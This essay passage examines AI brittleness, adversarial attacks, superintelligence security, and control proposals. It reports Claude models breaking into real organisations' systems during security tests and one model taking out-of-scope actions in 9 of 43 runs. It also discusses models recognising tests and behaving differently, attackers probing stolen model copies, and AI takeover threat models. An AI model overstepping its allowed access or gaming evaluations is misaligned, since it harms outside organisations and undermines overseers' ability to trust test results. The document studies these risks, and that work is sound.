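A fairer test would be to write a new exam against the latest models each year and record how long it takes to find enough questions the models get wrong. The search should take much longer each year if brittleness is shrinking, but about as long as before if it is only shifting to different questions. Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such exams regularly. They wrote and filtered their questions between May and late July 2026, which gives later exams a rough baseline.

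For accidental changes, the first reading seems mostly right. Users meet common conditions far more often than rare ones, and wider training data covers more of the common ones. Even if a weakness remains in rarer conditions, users will encounter it less often.

The case is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for the rare input that causes an error. The remaining errors may also be easier to exploit than you would expect from their number. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 11 questions every time it tried them, and other models often share such failures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking the same model again, or asking a second model to check the answer, would therefore often repeat the error.

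## Would a superintelligence be brittle, and how would its security problem differ?

Unlike today's general models, a superintelligence would surpass human experts at virtually every cognitive task, including finding the inputs that make AI systems fail and repairing those systems. It could then use these skills to reduce its own brittleness.

### Reasons to expect robustness

A system with broad knowledge has more ways to check an input. A narrow road-sign reader that sees a limit of 80 outside a school can use only the pixels. A system that also knows about schools, maps and pranks could conclude that someone has altered the sign. Aguirre (2025) makes a similar point about self-driving cars in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well, but Aguirre thinks that driving reliably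 enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the world.

A superintelligence could also search for its own weaknesses before anyone else found them. Suppose it starts with 1,000 weaknesses, and its self-testing has the same chance of finding and fixing each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of fixing each weakness | Weaknesses left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
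| 99% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

An attacker needs only one weakness, so a tester who finds 99% of a system's weaknesses has barely improved the odds that none remain. But a good enough tester would eventually find them all, and a superintelligence might be that good.

The independence assumption in this calculation is doubtful. The system would be searching with the same perception that contains the weaknesses, so it might overlook the ones that matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. Someone who knows that two lines in an illusion are equally long still sees one as longer, but can check with a ruler. A superintelligence might similarly keep a blind spot and work around it, as long as it realised that it needed to check. An attacker would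 look for inputs that gave it no reason to do so.

### Why high scores allow rare failures

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem easy to people. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can reach the same answers as a person by very different processes, so they expect it to fail in different places. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that mistake alone is weak evidence about its other abilities.

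This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar kinds of failure, but a weaker reason to expect frequent or serious ones, since a different process could also be a better one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that uneven systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. If "everything" includes never making a mistake that a person would avoid, a superintelligence is by definition at least as robust as a person. The remaining question is whether anyone could build such a system, or tell that they had.

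Definitions based on average performance don't set so high a standard. In the Legg-Hutter score, which adds up an agent's rewards across environments and gives simpler ones more weight, an opponent built to exploit the agent is just another environment. If the shortest description of that opponent takes 1,000 bits, then:

Cost of losing to the opponent ≤ 2^(−1000) ≈ 10^(−301)

The reward in any environment is at most 1, so an agent that loses completely in one environment lowers its score by no more than that environment's weight. For an opponent that takes a thousand bits to describe, this is about 10^(−301), a difference no practical test could detect in a score that is at most 1. Losing to a billion such opponents would lower the score by less than 10^(−292). A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of plain text, so most real opponents would probably take longer to describe and count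 for even less.

The score does penalise an agent that is easy to exploit in general. Complicated environments are so numerous that failing in all of them could lower the score noticeably. A fairly short program can also describe an opponent that learns from its games and adapts to whoever it plays, and that opponent gets more weight than one with a long list of prepared tricks. But an agent can still score highly with a severe weakness in a particular environment. An attacker chooses which environment the agent faces, so that environment's small weight in the score no longer matters.

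### What the Go programs can contribute

KataGo's losses show that skill alone doesn't make a system robust. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because KataGo can't study its own defeats as a superintelligence could. It can't read about the ring attack, ask a professional for advice or decide to practise against rings.

A superintelligence should learn to defend against such an attack at least as quickly as a human novice can, so it would be surprising if it lost to the same trick twice. This is reassuring in a board game, where a loss does little harm, but less so if the first failure does irreversible damage.

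The Go attackers also practised against a frozen network, which might not be possible with a superintelligence that kept learning. However, exact copying, one of the main advantages of digital minds, could help an attacker. A thief who stole the system's parameters could restart a copy after every failed attempt, so the copy would never learn that anyone was attacking it.

If a trick works once in 100,000 tries, someone would probably notice the attempts on the live system long before one succeeded. A thief with 1,000 stolen copies of the system, trying once a minute on each, would need about 100 minutes on average. The trick might then work on the live system, unless that system had changed since the theft.

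A superintelligence would therefore probably be much less brittle than today's systems in ordinary use, and would recover faster from a known trick. But this is far from proof that nobody could make it fail.

### Two security profiles

The main worry with a narrow system is what other people do to it, and a superintelligence would add the worry of what it, or whoever controls it, does to everyone else. The table compares a bank's fraud filter with a superintelligence that can act through computers and other people.

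| | Fraud filter | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset to protect | The bank's money, the filter's parameters and its training data | The system's parameters, and everything the system could affect |
| Possible attackers | People who profit from a wrong answer | Thieves and governments that want to use it, its own operators, and perhaps the system itself |
| Entry point | Payments, training data, stolen copies | The same kinds of access, plus documents it reads, people it deals with and permissions it holds |
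| Scale of harm | Limited by the payments it can approve | Potentially many organisations or countries at once |
| Chance of recovery | Usually good: the bank can switch it off and repay customers | Uncertain: people may be unable to stop the system or reverse the harm |

Theft is a good example of the difference. Someone who steals a bank's fraud filter learns how to get past it, and the bank can respond by changing the filter. Changing a superintelligence after it was stolen would still leave the thief with a working copy.

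Robustness can also make a superintelligence more dangerous to others. If a dictator controlled one that had no exploitable blind spots, the dictator's opponents could not disable it by tricking it. Aguirre argues that many risks would remain even if an AI reliably did what its operators wanted, because a few companies or governments could use it to take power from everyone else.

The number of possible attackers would probably grow as computing became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even without growing investment. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They also expect attackers and defenders to greatly increase their use of AI in contests such as cyber-defence. Attackers using a cheap copy of an older system might therefore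 face much stronger AI defences, but only where someone had paid for them.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Systems well short of superintelligence already pose some of this outward risk. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

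The models worked as intended, and no one had tricked them or tampered with their training. The risk fell on everyone who relies on that cryptography. A list of attacks on AI systems, such as NIST's, would not include this case, because the AI was not the target.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years, but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse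 of cryptography is imminent.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could name its targets. The December result was harder to handle because publishing the details could have helped criminals.

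Recovery is also slower than with a narrow system. A company can send its customers an updated malware filter in a day, but replacing cryptography means changing software and equipment in a huge number of organisations. New standards also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded if those messages relied on the weak algorithms for secrecy.

The case also supports a more hopeful view, because the people who found the weaknesses warned others before any known attack. Anthropic argues that early discovery gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. But early discovery helps defenders only while careful developers stay ahead, and the statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

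In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the group expects hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, as AI makes advanced hacking cheaper. Some signatories sell security products and so have an interest in the warning, but the December findings make it harder to dismiss.

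### Security tests that reached real systems

Models have also harmed outsiders without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

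These incidents partly resemble a narrow system's failure in a new setting, because behaviour that was acceptable in a simulation continued outside it. The Claude models' mistake about their situation led to a break-in because they could act, whereas a similar mistake by an image classifier would have produced a wrong label.

How much the configuration is to blame is disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic. One is that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, then later walked the letter back.

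The UK AI Security Institute allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a configuration mistake can't explain these actions. The testers in all these cases had turned off the safeguards that come with released models, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

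Finding such incidents is hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four cases. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case turned up while staff were preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious. No human team could read that many records, but a model reviewing related models may share the blind spots that caused the problem.

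### A low risk that depends on limited ability

An AI system can be safe because it is well-intentioned, because safeguards would stop it from acting against people's interests, or because it is too weak to do much harm. METR's review of Anthropic's safety case shows how much safety currently depends on systems being too weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's current models pose a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then covers the harm expected from known and unknown kinds of misalignment and the safeguards that might prevent that harm.

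In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the risk for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

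The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. An evaluator who sees only a developer's own account could easily miss a problem the developer has missed, so the review's criticism is probably more informative than its agreement.

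The argument that a system is safe because its abilities are limited also stops holding as those abilities grow, and it would not apply to a superintelligence at all. The Anthropic report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were also low in automated R&D, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

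Testing would have to take over, and it may not be ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Unlike a fraud filter, a general model might also recognise a test and behave differently, and then even a million good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

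Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap makes a sudden AI takeover unlikely. A plan with 100 steps that each succeed 95% of the time works less than 1% of the time, unless the agent can notice and correct its errors. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last. If the argument is right, making general models less brittle also adds risk, because the same improvement that helps an assistant finish a long task would help it finish a harmful one.

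### Aguirre's case for tools

Aguirre proposes that people stop short of superintelligence and build powerful tools instead. He thinks the most serious danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that a system with only one or two of these is easier to manage. His examples of the least problematic systems include a bidding program that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow and controllable.

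Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. We already have physicists and medical researchers, and they need better instruments rather than replacements. People could also combine tools into larger systems whose parts they can inspect, much like Drexler's collection of services. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, but he thinks the delay is worth it because people can still build superintelligence later, if they learn to do it safely, but can't reverse a catastrophe.

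The proposal has four main parts:

- Developers of large models would measure and report the computation they use.
- Governments would limit the total computation behind any model's output, initially to 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 operations a second.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for harm even without fault. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
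- Regulators would license systems in tiers, with the strictest safety requirements for the most capable.

Aguirre thinks such limits are enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But better algorithms would weaken them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, then after five years a developer could do 243 times as much with the same computation. Aguirre concedes that the limit might have to be lowered, or that computation might eventually become a poor measure of danger. He also says that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

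### Brittle tools and dangerous tools

Narrow tools can do serious harm by failing. Epic's first sepsis model missed many patients, although it was neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may have "exploitable" weaknesses because they are narrow. This makes AlphaGo an awkward example, because amateurs could exploit weaknesses in later, stronger Go programs. Those programs weren't robust, even though they were perfectly controllable and anyone could switch them off.

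One of the two remedies Aguirre suggests is to spend perhaps half of a model's computation on general training and the rest on a narrower range of tasks, so that near-human general intelligence supports superhuman skill in those tasks. This could reduce brittleness, but it also gives up some of the narrowness that made the tool easy to contain.

The other remedy is to require guarantees for any tool that acts on its own. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability that something will happen and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs suit the software around a model better than the model itself. A bank might prove that its payment system never approves more than £500 at a time, because that rule is exact, but it can't prove that its filter recognises every fraud, because nobody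 has an exact definition of fraud.

Skorburg gives Waymo as an example that favours tools. The company opened its driverless service in areas with good weather and simple roads, then expanded. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. A narrow system can evidently become very reliable when its operator controls where it operates. The San Francisco power cut showed that it can still face unusual conditions there.

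A tool can also be dangerous when it works as intended. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, since someone could use it to design a pathogen. The same concern applies to a program that only finds weaknesses in encryption, and only when asked. It would lack both generality and autonomy, and it would qualify fairly easily for an exemption under Aguirre's liability rules. Yet a skilled criminal could use it to threaten far more people than a general assistant that books flights would.

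Limits based on generality therefore need to be combined with separate limits for dangerous subjects, as Aguirre partly recognises. He describes tools as only "probably" manageable, and warns that people can usually remove the safety measures from a powerful model once its developer has released it for anyone to modify. Tools and superintelligence still differ, because a regulator can list the narrow subjects that worry it most and control access to those tools, whereas a superintelligence would combine every dangerous subject in one system.

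### Whether "superintelligence" is the right frame

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through technology. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who also use AI, and see few real-world tasks in which it would far outperform them. For example, they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or other geopolitical events.

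If AI doesn't greatly outperform people who have AI tools, familiar methods of control become more promising. A company can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these methods more than on training a model to have good aims. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer to spread power widely and make society more resilient. A strict limit on computation might leave power with a few approved companies.

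Their emphasis on power is useful because it explains why a fraud filter and a general agent of equal accuracy can pose such different risks. The prediction about people with tools is less certain. They accept that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If more tasks become like chess, people will add less to these teams, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that parts of mathematics may be moving that way.

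The cryptographic weaknesses are a fair test of both views. Resilience is the main response so far, since the remedy is for people and institutions to adopt existing standards. But AI found the weaknesses in months, and organisations that had planned to take years to switch must now try to do so much sooner.
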